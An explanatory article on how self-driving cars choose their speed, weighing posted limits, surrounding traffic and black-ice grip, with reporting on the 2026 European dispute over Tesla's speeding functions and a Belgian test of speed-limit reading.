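# How self-driving cars should choose their speed: posted limits, surrounding traffic and black ice

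## How a car's speed is set by law, by the road and by software

A self-driving car must continuously choose its speed. It can base that choice on the posted limit, the speed of surrounding traffic, or how much of the road ahead its sensors can detect and how well its tyres grip it. On most trips these lead to similar speeds, but they can differ, for example on a rural road where the limit is 100 km/h and traffic is moving at 112 km/h. It is early morning, the air is a degree or two above freezing, and a shaded bridge a few hundred metres ahead may be icy.

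The car must decide whether to drop below 100 km/h for the bridge, and whether to drive at 112 with the surrounding traffic on the clear stretch before it. Discussions of the subject often treat these as one decision. The law usually requires the slowing and usually forbids the speeding, so an argument for flexibility about one does not by itself justify flexibility about the other. The decisions still affect each other, because a car travelling at 112 has more speed to lose before the bridge, and the drivers behind may not expect it to slow down.

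### The posted limit and the basic speed rule

The posted limit is the maximum legal speed on a road, whether it appears on a sign or applies by default to that type of road. In California, according to Los Angeles County Public Works' *Speed Limits*, the maximum is 65 mph (105 km/h) on most highways and 55 mph (89 km/h) on two-lane undivided ones without other signs. The county says speed limits guide drivers "under normal conditions", so a posted limit doesn't account for ice on a particular morning. It may partly reflect how fast traffic usually moves, since the City of Chico, also in California, describes a survey of the speeds people actually drive as one of the most widely accepted bases for choosing a limit.

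The basic speed rule is the legal duty to drive no faster than is safe in the present conditions, even when that means driving below the posted limit. California's version, *CA Veh Code § 22350* (Justia, 2024), forbids any speed "greater than is reasonable or prudent" given the weather, visibility, traffic, and the surface and width of the road. Article 13 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention, similarly requires drivers to adapt their speed to the state of the road, the weather and the density of traffic, among other things, so that they can stop within their range of forward vision and short of any foreseeable obstruction. It also requires states to set maximum speed limits for all roads.

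Under the next section of the California code, Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 22351*, a speed within the limit is lawful unless someone clearly proves that it broke the basic speed rule. If the limit is what the code calls prima facie, a speed above it counts as unlawful unless the driver proves that it was safe at that time and place. This is why the law only "usually" forbids exceeding the limit. The basic speed rule lists traffic among its conditions, so a driver could in principle cite the surrounding flow to help prove that the speed was safe.

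Driving too slowly can also be an offence. Article 13 bars drivers from impeding others by travelling "abnormally slowly without proper cause". Waymo's *A need for the right speed* (2015) recounts how a police officer in Mountain View, California, stopped a prototype from Google's self-driving project for doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. The project argued that slow speeds are generally safer, since a car at 35 mph has twice the kinetic energy of one at 25 mph, and that other cars had lanes in which to pass. Ice on a bridge would surely be a proper cause for slowing. Suspected ice is less clearly a proper cause if the bridge turns out to be dry, though the US National Weather Service advises drivers to slow down even when they only suspect icy conditions.

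### Grip and black ice

Grip, which engineers write as μ, is the friction coefficient between tyre and road. It is the largest horizontal force the tyre can pass to the road, divided by the weight pressing the tyre down. Braking force and weight are both proportional to mass, so the mass cancels out and μ equals the car's maximum deceleration as a fraction of gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²). A car can shed about 28 km/h in each second of braking with a grip of 0.8, and about 7 km/h with a grip of 0.2.

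Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola, in *Friction as a Measure of Slippery Road Surfaces*, give a friction coefficient of 0.80 ± 0.10 as typical of dry asphalt and about 0.20 for hard ice. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed and inversely proportional to the friction coefficient. A car doing 100 km/h therefore needs about 50 m to stop on the dry road and about 200 m on the ice, where stopping takes more than 14 seconds. They point out that it is unrealistic to expect drivers to leave 200 m between cars, so the sensible response is to slow down. At 50 km/h, the car would stop on the ice in about 50 m, but on the road in the example it would be travelling 62 km/h slower than the traffic behind it.

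Even this assumes a grip of 0.20 on ice, which may be too high. *Safe Driving Distance and Speed for Collision Avoidance in Connected Vehicles* gives braking distances for icy roads, such as 15.7 m from 20 km/h, that correspond to a grip of 0.1. At that value, a car would have to cross the bridge at about 35 km/h to be able to stop within 50 m.

There are few measurements on real black ice, a thin, clear layer that looks like wet or bare road. Kurczyński and Zuska (2022) made some for *Analysis of the Impact of Invisible Road Icing on Selected Parameters*, using a Ford minibus on summer tyres. They wetted a test road, let the water freeze overnight, and made ten emergency stops from about 50 km/h on each of three surfaces.

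| Surface | Average braking distance from about 50 km/h |
|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 12.4 m |
| Wet asphalt, no puddles | 11.1 m |
| Black ice | 46.4 m |

The average deceleration on the ice, 2.27 m/s², implies a grip of about 0.23. This result comes from one vehicle on one road, and the tyres broke up the thin ice as the runs went on, which raised the grip in later tests. For thick, undamaged black ice, Kurczyński and Zuska cite earlier decelerations of 1.18 to 2.55 m/s², a grip of roughly 0.12 to 0.26. The wet road gripped as well as the dry one, perhaps because the water had washed off dust. Braking distance was therefore four times as long on the ice as on the wet road, although a driver or a camera can easily confuse the two surfaces.

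Black ice is hard to see because it is thin and contains few air bubbles, so the dark asphalt shows through. It can form without rain or snow. Loyd and Weiford (2017) describe a dry week in the north-western United States in which supercooled fog droplets settled on road surfaces at or below freezing and glazed them with ice. More often, rain or meltwater refreezes at night when the temperature hovers around zero, according to *What is black ice?* (Handwerk, 2026), which draws on interviews with a meteorologist and a pavement engineer. Even exhaust vapour can freeze onto the road at junctions where cars idle. The ice tends to lie in patches, and it can persist when a car's thermometer reads above freezing, because the pavement may be colder than the air.

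Ice is also more slippery at temperatures near zero. Kurczyński and Zuska cite tests by Klein-Paste and Sinha in which rubber gripped ice worst close to the melting point and better as the ice grew colder. In *Experimental Study on Wet Skid Resistance of Asphalt Pavements in Icy Conditions*, a millimetre of ice cut the skid resistance of asphalt from 70–80 to about 10 on a standard pendulum test, and the resistance fell further as the ice began to melt.

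Bridges freeze before ordinary roads because they lose heat faster. An ordinary road loses heat to the cold air through its surface but gains some from the warmer ground beneath. *Why do bridges ice before the road?* (The Weather Guys, 2017) explains that a bridge loses heat through its top, sides and underside, has no ground to warm it, and is often made of steel and concrete, which conduct heat well. The bridge in the example is also shaded, which keeps the sun from warming the pavement, so ice that formed overnight lasts longer into the morning.

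Nobody can tell a road's grip from the weather alone. Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola photographed two nearby roads at the same moment, in light snow and with the surface at about −6 °C. One had a grip below 0.40 in its wheel tracks and the other above 0.60, because of a small difference in salt. *Winter Maintenance Performance Measurement Using Friction Testing* (Zein, 2009) reports a Swedish experiment that found drivers very poor at judging how slippery a road is. Traffic that keeps crossing the bridge at 112 km/h is therefore weak evidence that the bridge is dry.

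### How software arrives at a speed

Conventional driving software repeats four steps many times a second. The first is sensing. Cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supply the positions and speeds of nearby objects. The software reads speed signs from the camera images or looks up the limit in a stored map, and works out the sight distance, which is how far ahead it can confirm that the road is clear. The 2015 Google prototypes also had software to recognise sirens. After detecting one, they drove more cautiously until the software had located it more precisely.

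Next, the prediction software estimates where other vehicles and pedestrians will be over the coming seconds. The planning software then compares possible paths, each with a speed for every point along it, and picks one. Finally, the control software turns the chosen speed into commands to the motor and brakes and corrects them as the car's measured speed drifts from the target.

It is in planning that the limit, the traffic and the road meet. One way to build a planner is to give it explicit caps and let the lowest one win:

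v = min(v_limit, v_lead, v_curve, v_sight)

Here v_limit is the posted limit, perhaps with a margin, and v_lead is the speed that keeps a safe gap to the vehicle in front. The term v_sight is the highest speed from which the car can still stop within its sight distance. The curve cap, v_curve, comes from the grip available for turning. On a flat bend of radius R the tyres can hold the car up to a speed of √(μgR), which for a 300 m bend is about 175 km/h at a grip of 0.8 and about 62 km/h at 0.1. (A real planner would stay well below either figure.)

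An engineer or a court can find from such a planner's log which cap was in force. But two of the caps depend on μ, which the car can seldom determine. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) treats the maximum available grip as a long-standing estimation problem and explains that the maximum can be observed only when the tyres are near their limit. A car cruising gently towards the bridge is far from that limit. If the planner assumes dry asphalt, it will calculate its caps correctly from the wrong μ, and the car will reach the bridge far too fast.

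The main alternative replaces most of these steps with one neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. Engineers commonly train such a network by imitation learning, adjusting it until it reproduces what human drivers did in recorded situations. Its code need not contain the posted limit. If the recorded drivers did 112 km/h on roads like this one, the network will tend towards 112 as well. If they slowed for frosty bridges, it may learn to do the same, provided that the frost was visible in the images and appeared often enough in the recordings. Black ice is hard to see in images and rare in recordings. Engineers can influence the network's behaviour by choosing which recordings to use, by rewarding some behaviour in further training, or by placing a hard cap outside the network, so practical systems often combine the two designs. But to find out what a pure network will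 do at the bridge, engineers have to test it there or in a simulation.

### Who is driving

Choosing a speed is a different kind of decision for a driver assistance system than for an automated driving system. A driver assistance system steers, accelerates and brakes while a human supervises and stays responsible. An automated driving system does the whole driving task with nobody supervising, as in a robotaxi. Systems are usually classified on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5 kept by SAE International, an engineering standards body. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public-education campaign, reproduces the scale's test, under which people using driver support features are driving even with their feet off the pedals, and people using automated driving features are not driving even in the driver's seat. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to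 Driving Automation Systems* (2021) places automated driving systems at Levels 3 to 5 and counts avoiding crashes as part of their function.

With driver assistance, a person can see the frost on the bridge railing and brake, and that person is responsible for the 112 km/h. An automated driving system has to handle both the speed and the ice by itself. Its designers can narrow the task by excluding freezing weather from its operating conditions, which are the roads, weather and speeds they design it for. The system must then recognise when it has left those conditions, which is hard if the bridge is the only icy spot for miles. The SAE levels do not determine who is liable. *Automated driving*, an older summary of the standard, describes them as "technical rather than legal". Lawmakers have begun to write separate rules. For example, *Amendments to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (Tractatenblad,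 2021) adds a legal definition of an automated driving system to the Vienna Convention.

There are three views on how fast the car should go on this road. The first is that it should never exceed the posted limit of 100 km/h, however fast other vehicles are going. The second is that it should keep pace with surrounding traffic, here at or near 112 km/h, because a vehicle moving much slower than those around it is itself a hazard. The third is that it should base its speed on sight distance and grip, and approach the bridge slowly enough to stop on ice, even if that means driving at half the posted limit or less.

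## The case for never exceeding the posted limit

On this view, the posted limit is a maximum, and the car may go slower whenever conditions call for it. Keeping to the limit helps a little at the bridge in the example, because with a grip of 0.2, a car braking from 100 km/h stops in about 50 m less than one braking from 112 km/h. But keeping to the limit is not enough by itself to deal with ice.

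In 2026 this view became one side of a dispute in Europe over Tesla Assisted Driving, a driver assistance system that Tesla had called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) until that autumn. Two of its European functions can take a car above the limit. Speed Offset lets the driver choose a margin above the limit the car detects, and Contextual Max Speed can raise the car's maximum speed according to its surroundings, including other traffic.

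The Swedish Transport Administration, which manages the country's state roads, objected to Tesla's system in a letter of 30 April to the EU committee that will vote on it. The administration wrote that "allowing automated systems to systematically exceed legal speed limits" risks undermining both the law and the safety benefits people expect from automation, according to a Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE, for which Reuters obtained the letter. It recommended a vote against the system unless Tesla removed the ability to speed. Electrek reported that an investigator at a separate body, the Swedish Transport Agency, had already written of being "quite surprised" that Tesla let the system speed at all.

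The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit that campaigns for safer roads, followed on 29 September with a position paper and a press release, *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026). It asked the EU to reject the two functions, but not the whole system. According to Europa Press' *Grupo de seguridad de la UE pide retrasar la votación* (2026), ETSC said that Contextual Max Speed lets a vehicle use other drivers' offences to justify its own, and that approving either function would give every manufacturer a model for ignoring speed limits. The vote could take place on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

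### Why a car should keep to the limit when people do not

The important word in the Swedish letter is "systematically". A person who drives at 112 km/h makes that choice on one road on one day, but a manufacturer that builds it into its software makes it for every car that runs the software, and can change it for all of them overnight. Tesla's version 14, released in October 2025, replaced the setting that let drivers pick their own margin above the limit with a range of fixed profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max. A reviewer at Electrek complained about losing control of the margin but was happy for the car to speed, since "nobody wants a robot doing exactly 50 in a 50 zone" when traffic is flowing at 60.

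Self-driving cars that speed could also lead to higher limits where authorities base limits partly on surveys of actual speeds. If a software default made a large share of the surveyed cars drive 10% over the limit, the results would support raising it.

Tesla responds, according to InsideEVs, that the human driver remains in control of the car. Officials in Denmark and Estonia, which have both allowed the system, told Reuters that the driver is responsible, including for speed. That determines who pays the fine but has little effect on how often the car speeds. A driver sets the offset once, and the software then adds it to each limit it detects, whether on a motorway or outside a school. *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity*, on the Czech motoring site Auto.cz, cites ETSC's figure of 50% for the largest offset, which turns a limit of 50 km/h into a maximum of 75 and a limit of 30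 into 45. Still, the fleet argument is weaker against Speed Offset, which a driver can leave at zero, than against a default set by the manufacturer, and it is strongest against an automated driving system, where nobody in the car has chosen the speed setting.

The second argument is that speeding endangers people outside the car. Its occupants accept some risk in return for saving time, but a child on the pavement bears risk without any benefit. Suppose a car has a tyre-road friction coefficient of 0.8 and needs one second to react. From 30 km/h it stops in just under 13 m. From 45 km/h it travels 12.5 m before it begins to brake, so it would hit a child standing 13 m away at about 44 km/h. Even with a reaction time of half a second, a car that starts at 45 km/h is still doing 39 km/h after 8.6 m, the distance in which it would have stopped from 30 km/h.

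Some limits exist almost entirely to protect people on foot or on bicycles. In Belgian residential zones, where the limit is 20 km/h, children are allowed to play across the full width of the street. Keeping pace with other cars may help a self-driving car avoid colliding with them, but it does not protect the children. This argument is much weaker on a motorway, where there is normally nobody on foot and the people at risk outside the car are in other cars, many of them going just as fast.

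A fixed ceiling is also easy to test. An inspector needs only a road with a known limit and an accurate record of the car's speed. In *Article 39*, its dashboard about the European approval, Tesla instead asks to drive "the appropriate speed for the surrounding traffic conditions" even above the detected limit. To check that, an inspector would have to record the speeds of nearby vehicles, decide which of them counted, and judge how much speeding was appropriate. Even if Tesla published a formula, such as the median speed of the cars within 100 m, capped at 10% over the limit, the inspector would still have to stage the traffic. However, a car can pass the simpler test and still be unsafe, for example by crossing an icy bridge at 100 km/h where the limit allows it.

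ETSC's complaint about other drivers' offences matters because those offences are common. In *Advancing Vision Zero* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo analysed more than a million speed observations on surface streets in Phoenix and San Francisco and found 33–49% of human drivers speeding, depending on the type of road. Older ETSC figures in a seminar summary from the Global Road Safety Facility (2020) put the share at 35–75% on urban roads, depending on the country, and 23–59% on motorways. If self-driving cars could treat widespread speeding as permission, the limit would stop constraining them on much of the network, starting with the roads where people ignore it most.

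California's defence for drivers who exceed a prima facie limit does little to weaken the case for never exceeding the posted limit. The defence covers one driver on one occasion, so a manufacturer could not treat it as general permission to program cars to exceed the limit.

Finally, a car that keeps to the limit may slow the drivers behind it. Streetsblog California's opinion piece *Waymo may finally teach Americans the speed limit* (2025) treats this as a benefit to a public used to drivers going 5 or 10 mph over the limit. It objects to a *New York Times* article that listed law-abiding driving among the drawbacks of robotaxis because being stuck behind one is no fun.

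The size of the effect depends on whether other drivers can pass. On a street with one lane each way and no overtaking, a single compliant car sets the speed for everyone queued behind it. If one car in twenty keeps strictly to the limit, a driver with ten cars ahead in the line has a 40% chance of being behind at least one such car (1 − 0.95¹⁰). On a road with several lanes, most drivers will go round it. Those who can't pass lose little time, since driving at 100 km/h instead of 112 adds about 39 seconds to every 10 km. A separate and more serious question is whether the difference in speed is dangerous.

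### What robotaxi operators do

Waymo (2023) states that, "unlike humans", its system is designed to follow the applicable speed limits. Its cars measure the speed of other vehicles, which the company says helps them predict what those vehicles will do next, but it does not offer those speeds as a reason to speed up. Waymo has also made obeying speed limits part of its case to the public. In *Potential Safety Benefits Associated with Speed Limit Compliance*, its researchers Campolettano, Kusano and Victor (2025) set out to estimate what two US cities would gain if every driver kept to the limit on surface streets.

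Even Waymo's rule has exceptions. Sherwood News' *To speed or not to speed* reports that its cars may go slightly above the limit to change lanes, for example, and will drop below it near construction. Waymo opened freeway rides to customers in three metropolitan areas in November 2025. Understanding AI reports that its cars obey the limit on freeways "except in rare situations" and may end up much slower than the vehicles around them. The limit on some of these freeways is 65 mph (105 km/h), according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Will Finally Let Its Cars Take The Freeway*.

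In practice, "never" therefore means "almost never", but the exceptions barely weaken the case for the rule. A car that briefly goes a little over the limit to finish a lane change has no reason to keep speeding afterwards, unlike one that matches speeding traffic, which may do so for the whole trip.

Tesla's robotaxis, by contrast, go 5 mph or more over the limit in videos from their limited launch, according to Sherwood News. Tesla enthusiasts who took part defended this as safer because it matched the traffic. The outlet suggests that the cars speed because Tesla trains its software on real drivers and presumably does not screen out the ones who speed. If so, the speeding may be partly a by-product of imitation learning.

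### How a car finds out the limit

All these arguments depend on the software having the right limit. If it uses a limit of 50 km/h on a street where the posted limit is 30, the car can stay within the software's limit and still drive 20 km/h too fast. This is the most serious problem for the position because it arises even when everyone involved wants the car to comply.

Tesla's system gets the speed limit from both cameras and stored maps, and each can fail. Finding a sign in the camera image and reading its number is easier than working out which road the sign applies to and how far the limit extends. A sign for an exit may be visible from the motorway. A zone sign stands only at the entrance to the zone, so the software must keep applying that limit through every turn until the car passes a sign marking the end of the zone.

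Some speed limits are not posted as a number on the road. The Belgian traffic code, reproduced in the Belgian police's *De regels van een fietszone* (2025), caps speed in cycle zones at 30 km/h and forbids motor vehicles to overtake cyclists there. To comply, a car's software must recognise the type of street it is on and already have the rules for that type stored.

Other limits apply only at certain hours. After 100 days on the road with Tesla's system, researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) reported having to intervene more than 90% of the time at time-restricted limits such as school zones. On one occasion the car did obey a school-zone limit, but in the evening, well after school hours.

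A map can supply the limit where no sign is visible. But it goes out of date when an authority changes a limit, and it may lack the temporary limits at roadworks. If the car's estimated position is off by a few metres, the software may also use the limit for a parallel road. When the map and the camera disagree, the software needs a rule for choosing between them, and a bad rule can discard the correct limit.

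### The Belgian test

Something like that may have happened in Brussels. Johanna.be, a Belgian non-profit that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove a new Tesla Model 3 for about 400 km over three days in July 2026. It published the results on 24 September in *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026). The testers left Speed Offset at zero and Contextual Max Speed off, so neither function that ETSC opposes affected the car's speed. They drove in the Standard driving mode on dry roads.

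The car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches of road with a 30 km/h limit, or 55%. Its top speeds on those 16 stretches averaged 44 km/h. Several news reports give that figure as the car's average speed, but Auto.cz's more detailed *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* explains that the testers averaged the highest speed the system reached on each stretch, so its typical speed was lower. A pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30, according to a World Health Organization figure cited by Johanna.be. In clearly marked zones with free-flowing traffic, the car exceeded the limit on 59% of stretches, with top speeds averaging close to 46 km/h.

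On about 90% of the 30 km/h stretches, the car displayed the wrong limit, usually 50. This happened even more often than it drove at the wrong speed. In many cases it had first read the sign correctly. According to Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België*, the 30 appeared on the screen, and a few seconds later, with no new sign in sight, the car switched to 50 and adjusted its speed to match. A stored map value may have overridden the camera, or the software may not have treated the sign as covering a whole zone. The test does not show which, but in either case the error came after the camera had read the sign correctly.

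The car displayed the wrong limit on about 26 of the 29 stretches but sped on only 16, so on at least ten or so it stayed within 30 km/h while showing the driver a wrong limit. Slower traffic or a narrow street may have held it back. An inspector could not count on the car to comply again on an empty road.

The car also had trouble on streets with special rules. It exceeded the 20 km/h limit in 5 of 12 residential zones, with peaks averaging about 26 km/h. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, quotes the finding that the car displayed the correct limit on none of the six cycle streets. It also kept trying to overtake cyclists there, and on one drive the supervising driver had to abort four attempts to pass the same cyclist. Belgian officials had expected these difficulties. EVwire reports that an earlier 5,000 km test for the Belgian approval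 was designed to cover cycle streets, the detection of built-up areas and supplementary signs.

A campaigning group ran this small test on one car with one version of the software. The testers also chose places where they expected limits to matter. Even if the 29 stretches had been a random sample, the true rate of speeding could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 72%. But the error on the screen was so frequent that chance is an unlikely explanation, and other drivers have had similar problems. In a separate drive in the Netherlands, the Tesla often went at the wrong speed, according to CleanTechnica (2026). Johanna.be also described the system as generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists.

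Tesla did not respond to Reuters about the test. Earlier that month it had published figures from more than 100 million km of European driving, in which its cars had 4.1 times fewer collisions with the system active than when people drove them manually. Those figures count collisions, so they don't show whether the system misreads speed limits. The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which had approved the system in Belgium, told Reuters that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible", which puts drivers in a difficult position when the screen shows 50 in a 30 zone.

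### Better limits or a looser ceiling

The Brussels test is a reason to give the car correct limits, not to abandon a strict ceiling. The Tesla had a ceiling but sped because the number was wrong. Johanna.be tried a Citroën C3 with ordinary sign recognition on the same roads. Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* reports that the C3 got all seven limits right, while the Tesla got only one. Seven signs is a small sample, and the C3 might well do worse at a school zone in the evening, but the comparison shows that the signs were legible and that an inexpensive car could read them.

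An offset is also more dangerous when the car misreads the limit. If a car mistakes a 30 km/h limit for 50 and the driver has chosen the largest Speed Offset, its maximum becomes 75 km/h, two and a half times the legal limit. Road authorities, which set the limits, could help by publishing each one in machine-readable form, with its exact boundaries and hours.

The car will sometimes still be unsure of the limit, so its software needs a rule for those cases. Taking the lowest plausible limit works well in town, where driving at 30 on a 50 km/h street has little downside. On a motorway, it could make a car brake hard from 120 km/h because its camera picked up a 50 sign on the adjacent exit. ETSC accepts that road layout, markings and infrastructure can help to identify the limit, which would resolve many such cases. It rejects using the speed of other traffic, because speeding drivers are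 not a reliable guide to the limit.

That reason is much less convincing when the choice is between 50 and 120 and every car on the road is doing 115 than when it is between 30 and 50, as in Brussels, where traffic doing 44 would suggest the wrong limit. A designer could let the software use traffic speed to help rule out an absurd reading, while still forbidding the car to exceed whichever limit the software settles on. ETSC's proposal would prohibit even this limited use of traffic speed.

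## The case for keeping pace with surrounding traffic

In its mildest form, this position lets a car use surrounding traffic to rule out an absurd speed limit. In its full form, the car in the example should drive at about 112 km/h on the clear stretch before the bridge because the vehicles around it do, even if there is no doubt that the limit is 100. Most versions that companies have built cap how far the car can exceed the limit.

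### How a slow car affects the vehicles behind it

If 1,000 vehicles an hour pass a point on a road with room to overtake, all doing 112 km/h, there are about nine vehicles on each kilometre. Vehicles will catch up with a car doing a steady 100 km/h about 107 times an hour, or roughly once for every kilometre it drives. Each of those drivers has to brake or change lanes, and a lane change can force someone else to brake. Vehicles would catch up with the car half as often if it drove at 106 km/h, and never at 112.

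Drivers choose a range of speeds, so any car will pass some vehicles while others pass it. A car travelling at the median speed is involved in the fewest passes, so the natural target for a self-driving car keeping pace with traffic is the median speed rather than the speed of the fastest vehicle.

But a pass is much more dangerous when the car ahead is far slower. A driver doing 112 km/h, 100 m behind a car doing 100 km/h, has 30 seconds before reaching it. If the car is doing 50 km/h, the driver has less than six. The argument is therefore much stronger against a car going far below the limit than against one that keeps to it. How often such encounters end in crashes is an empirical question.

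California's 2014 Driver Handbook also warned human drivers that driving slower than other vehicles can be "just as dangerous as speeding, if not more dangerous", according to a reader who quoted it in the discussion under Slashdot's *Google's Driverless Cars Capable of Exceeding Speed Limit* (2014). A slow driver may cause a rear-end collision or make others swerve. The quoted passage told drivers holding up the fast lane to move right and let others pass, but it did not advise anyone to exceed the limit.

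Moving over is harder when a car is joining a motorway, because it has to fit into a gap between vehicles that are already at speed. If it joins at 80 km/h with a vehicle doing 112 km/h 45 m behind it, that vehicle will reach it in about five seconds unless its driver brakes. If it joins at 100 km/h, the vehicle will take more than 13 seconds, which gives both of them time to adjust. Merging is a good reason to reach the limit before the end of the slip road. At most it justifies going over the limit for a few seconds, which Waymo's exception for lane changes already permits.

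The position is most persuasive when the software has the wrong limit, because keeping pace with traffic may then bring the car closer to the legal speed. Tesla's *Speed Assist*, an older Model 3 manual, warns that GPS can place the car on a surface street when it is on a nearby motorway. A car that strictly obeyed the resulting limit might do 50 km/h among vehicles doing 115. Tesla reports that in its own tests in six European cities, on routes it had deliberately made unusually difficult, the safety driver had to step in at 68 of 3,539 digital speed signs.

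### The 85th percentile and the tolerated excess

When the software has the right limit, the case for speeding depends on why traffic is exceeding it. To set a limit, engineers in the United States commonly start from the 85th-percentile speed, which 85% of drivers do not exceed. They measure speeds in good weather, counting only vehicles that aren't stuck behind slower ones. They usually round the result to a multiple of 5 mph, and they may lower it for hazards that drivers can't easily see, such as a concealed junction.

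The reasoning is that most drivers judge a reasonable speed fairly well, so a limit should be high enough that only the fastest few break it. On this view, a much lower limit creates the differences in speed it ought to prevent, because some drivers obey it and others don't. The weakness of the method is that drivers judge risk from inside the car. On a wide, straight street, they may choose a speed that feels comfortable to them but is dangerous for someone crossing on foot.

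The method complicates the case for speeding. Suppose that speeds on the road in the example follow a bell curve with an average of 112 km/h and a standard deviation of 10 km/h. The 85th percentile is then about 122 km/h, so the authority would have set a limit of about 120 km/h if it had used the method, and a car keeping to that limit would outpace most of the traffic. The actual limit of 100 km/h is at about the 12th percentile.

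A law-abiding car therefore drives much slower than the surrounding traffic mainly where the authority set the limit in some other way, or where its survey is out of date. Sometimes the limit is a default for that type of road, and nobody has checked whether it suits the particular stretch. But an authority may also have chosen a low limit to protect pedestrians, as in the Belgian residential zones, and a car that matches the traffic there defeats that purpose.

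On city streets, a car may not need to speed at all to be in the middle of the traffic. Waymo found 33–49% of human drivers speeding in Phoenix and San Francisco, which puts the limits there at about the 51st to 67th percentile of observed speeds. A car driving exactly at the limit would already be at or slightly above the median. (Slow-moving queues may pull these percentiles up, so on an empty street the limit could sit lower in the distribution.)

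Drivers also expect some speeding to go unpunished. Alain Kornhauser, a transportation professor at Princeton, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Automated Cars Need New Traffic Laws* that driving laws come with a "wink". He argued that everyone knows a 55 mph limit permits nine more, and asked why the limit isn't written as 64. If the authorities and the police both expect drivers to go 64, a car that keeps to 55 is following a limit that nobody else thinks is in force.

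The tolerance for speeding is hard to program because it is unwritten and varies from place to place. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* puts it at 10 to 20 km/h in Quebec. An authority that published its tolerance would in effect raise the limit, and drivers might then expect a further margin. Kornhauser's complaint is an argument for honest limits, so it supports speeding by self-driving cars only as long as authorities leave the limits as they are.

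### Google, Delphi and Templeton

Google's self-driving project once favored keeping pace with traffic over strictly following the limit. *Look, no hands! Test driving a Google car* (Ingrassia, 2014), a Reuters story from August 2014, describes a ride in Mountain View. Dmitri Dolgov, the project's lead software engineer, explained that the car mostly kept to the limit but could exceed it by up to 10 mph (16 km/h) when traffic conditions warranted. According to BusinessTech's reprint of the story, *What's it like to ride in a self-driving car?*, Dolgov said research showed that sticking to the limit can be dangerous when other cars are going much faster.

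The British transport department told the BBC that speed limits "will still apply to driverless cars", according to Road Safety GB's *Google’s driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit* (2014).

Google let its cars exceed the limit by at most 10 mph, so a car among vehicles doing 30 mph over the limit would still have gone at least 20 mph slower than they did. A fixed margin is also least suited to the slowest streets, because 10 mph adds 40% to a limit of 25 mph but only 15% to a limit of 65 mph.

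A year later, a police officer in Mountain View stopped the project's slow prototype to educate its operators about impeding traffic. But the department considered the speed lawful, according to Fortune (2015), and the operators got no ticket. Google's project was an early and prominent supporter of keeping pace, but it has since become Waymo, whose cars keep to the limit with rare exceptions.

The car-parts maker Delphi tried strict compliance in April 2015, when it sent a prototype Audi from San Francisco to New York. The car obeyed every traffic law and kept to the speed limit even when that held up other drivers. IEEE Spectrum reports that Michael Pozsar, Delphi's director of electronic controls, later recalled "all kinds of indecent hand gestures" from the drivers around it. The drive shows that a compliant car annoys people, which matters if annoyed drivers overtake recklessly. But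 Pozsar's anecdote is about rudeness, and a single trip provides little evidence about crashes.

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, had made a more careful argument two years earlier. Posting as brad (2013), in *The numbers say let Robocars exceed the speed limit*, he wrote that travel might be safer overall if the cars could speed "in the same way humans do, at the request of humans". He preferred a limit that people respect, such as the 130 km/h limit on French motorways, and saw speeding by self-driving cars as a stopgap until other countries adopted such limits.

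Templeton's condition that a human must ask for the extra speed fits driver assistance better than robotaxis. A driver who asks for 112 km/h can see the road and is responsible for the choice. A robotaxi passenger might ask for the same speed to catch a flight, but has no duty to watch the road and may not be able to see it.

All these arguments also assume that self-driving cars do not affect the speed of other traffic. That is reasonable for one prototype crossing a continent, but less so for a manufacturer with many cars on the road. If enough of its cars kept to the limit, traffic would slow down, and the reason for exceeding the limit would weaken.

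### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla drivers in the United States choose among five profiles, with Sloth as the default. According to the US manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the profile affects how fast the car drives and how often it changes lanes to gain speed. The system combines the profile with navigation data, the posted limit, the speed of other vehicles and historical data from other Teslas.

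The manual describes the profiles without giving numbers, but an owner gives some in a review of version 14.2.1, Teslarati's *Tesla tinkering with Speed Profiles on FSD v14.2.1 has gone too far*.

| Profile | Tesla's description | Speed the Teslarati reviewer observed |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit | – |
| Chill | Slower lanes, minimal lane changes | – |
| Standard | Normal speed, adjusted to match the flow of traffic | 4–5 mph over the limit |
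| Hurry | Faster, with more frequent lane changes | 10 mph over the limit and no more |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes | Similar to surrounding traffic |

In the reviewer's experience, Standard and Hurry worked like fixed margins, and only Mad Max followed the traffic. The reviewer disliked this, arguing that if traffic is doing 75 mph in a 65 mph zone, the car should do 75, and the profile should govern only how readily it overtakes. This is the strongest version of the case for keeping pace, and it sets no obvious upper limit on speed. The same reviewer reports traffic in the low to mid-80s in a 55 mph zone, where keeping pace would mean driving about 50% over the limit.

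Other drivers have had more trouble with the profiles. An Electrek writer got a speeding ticket in Quebec after Standard took the car to 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, less than two minutes after the writer switched the system on. That is 28 km/h over the limit, far more than the 4–5 mph (6–8 km/h) that the Teslarati reviewer saw. Tesla may have changed the software between the two accounts, or the car may have had the wrong limit. Electrek reports that other owners have the same problem on that road, so the cause could also be historical data from other Teslas. In that case, the car would be matching the speed of earlier traffic rather than the cars around it.

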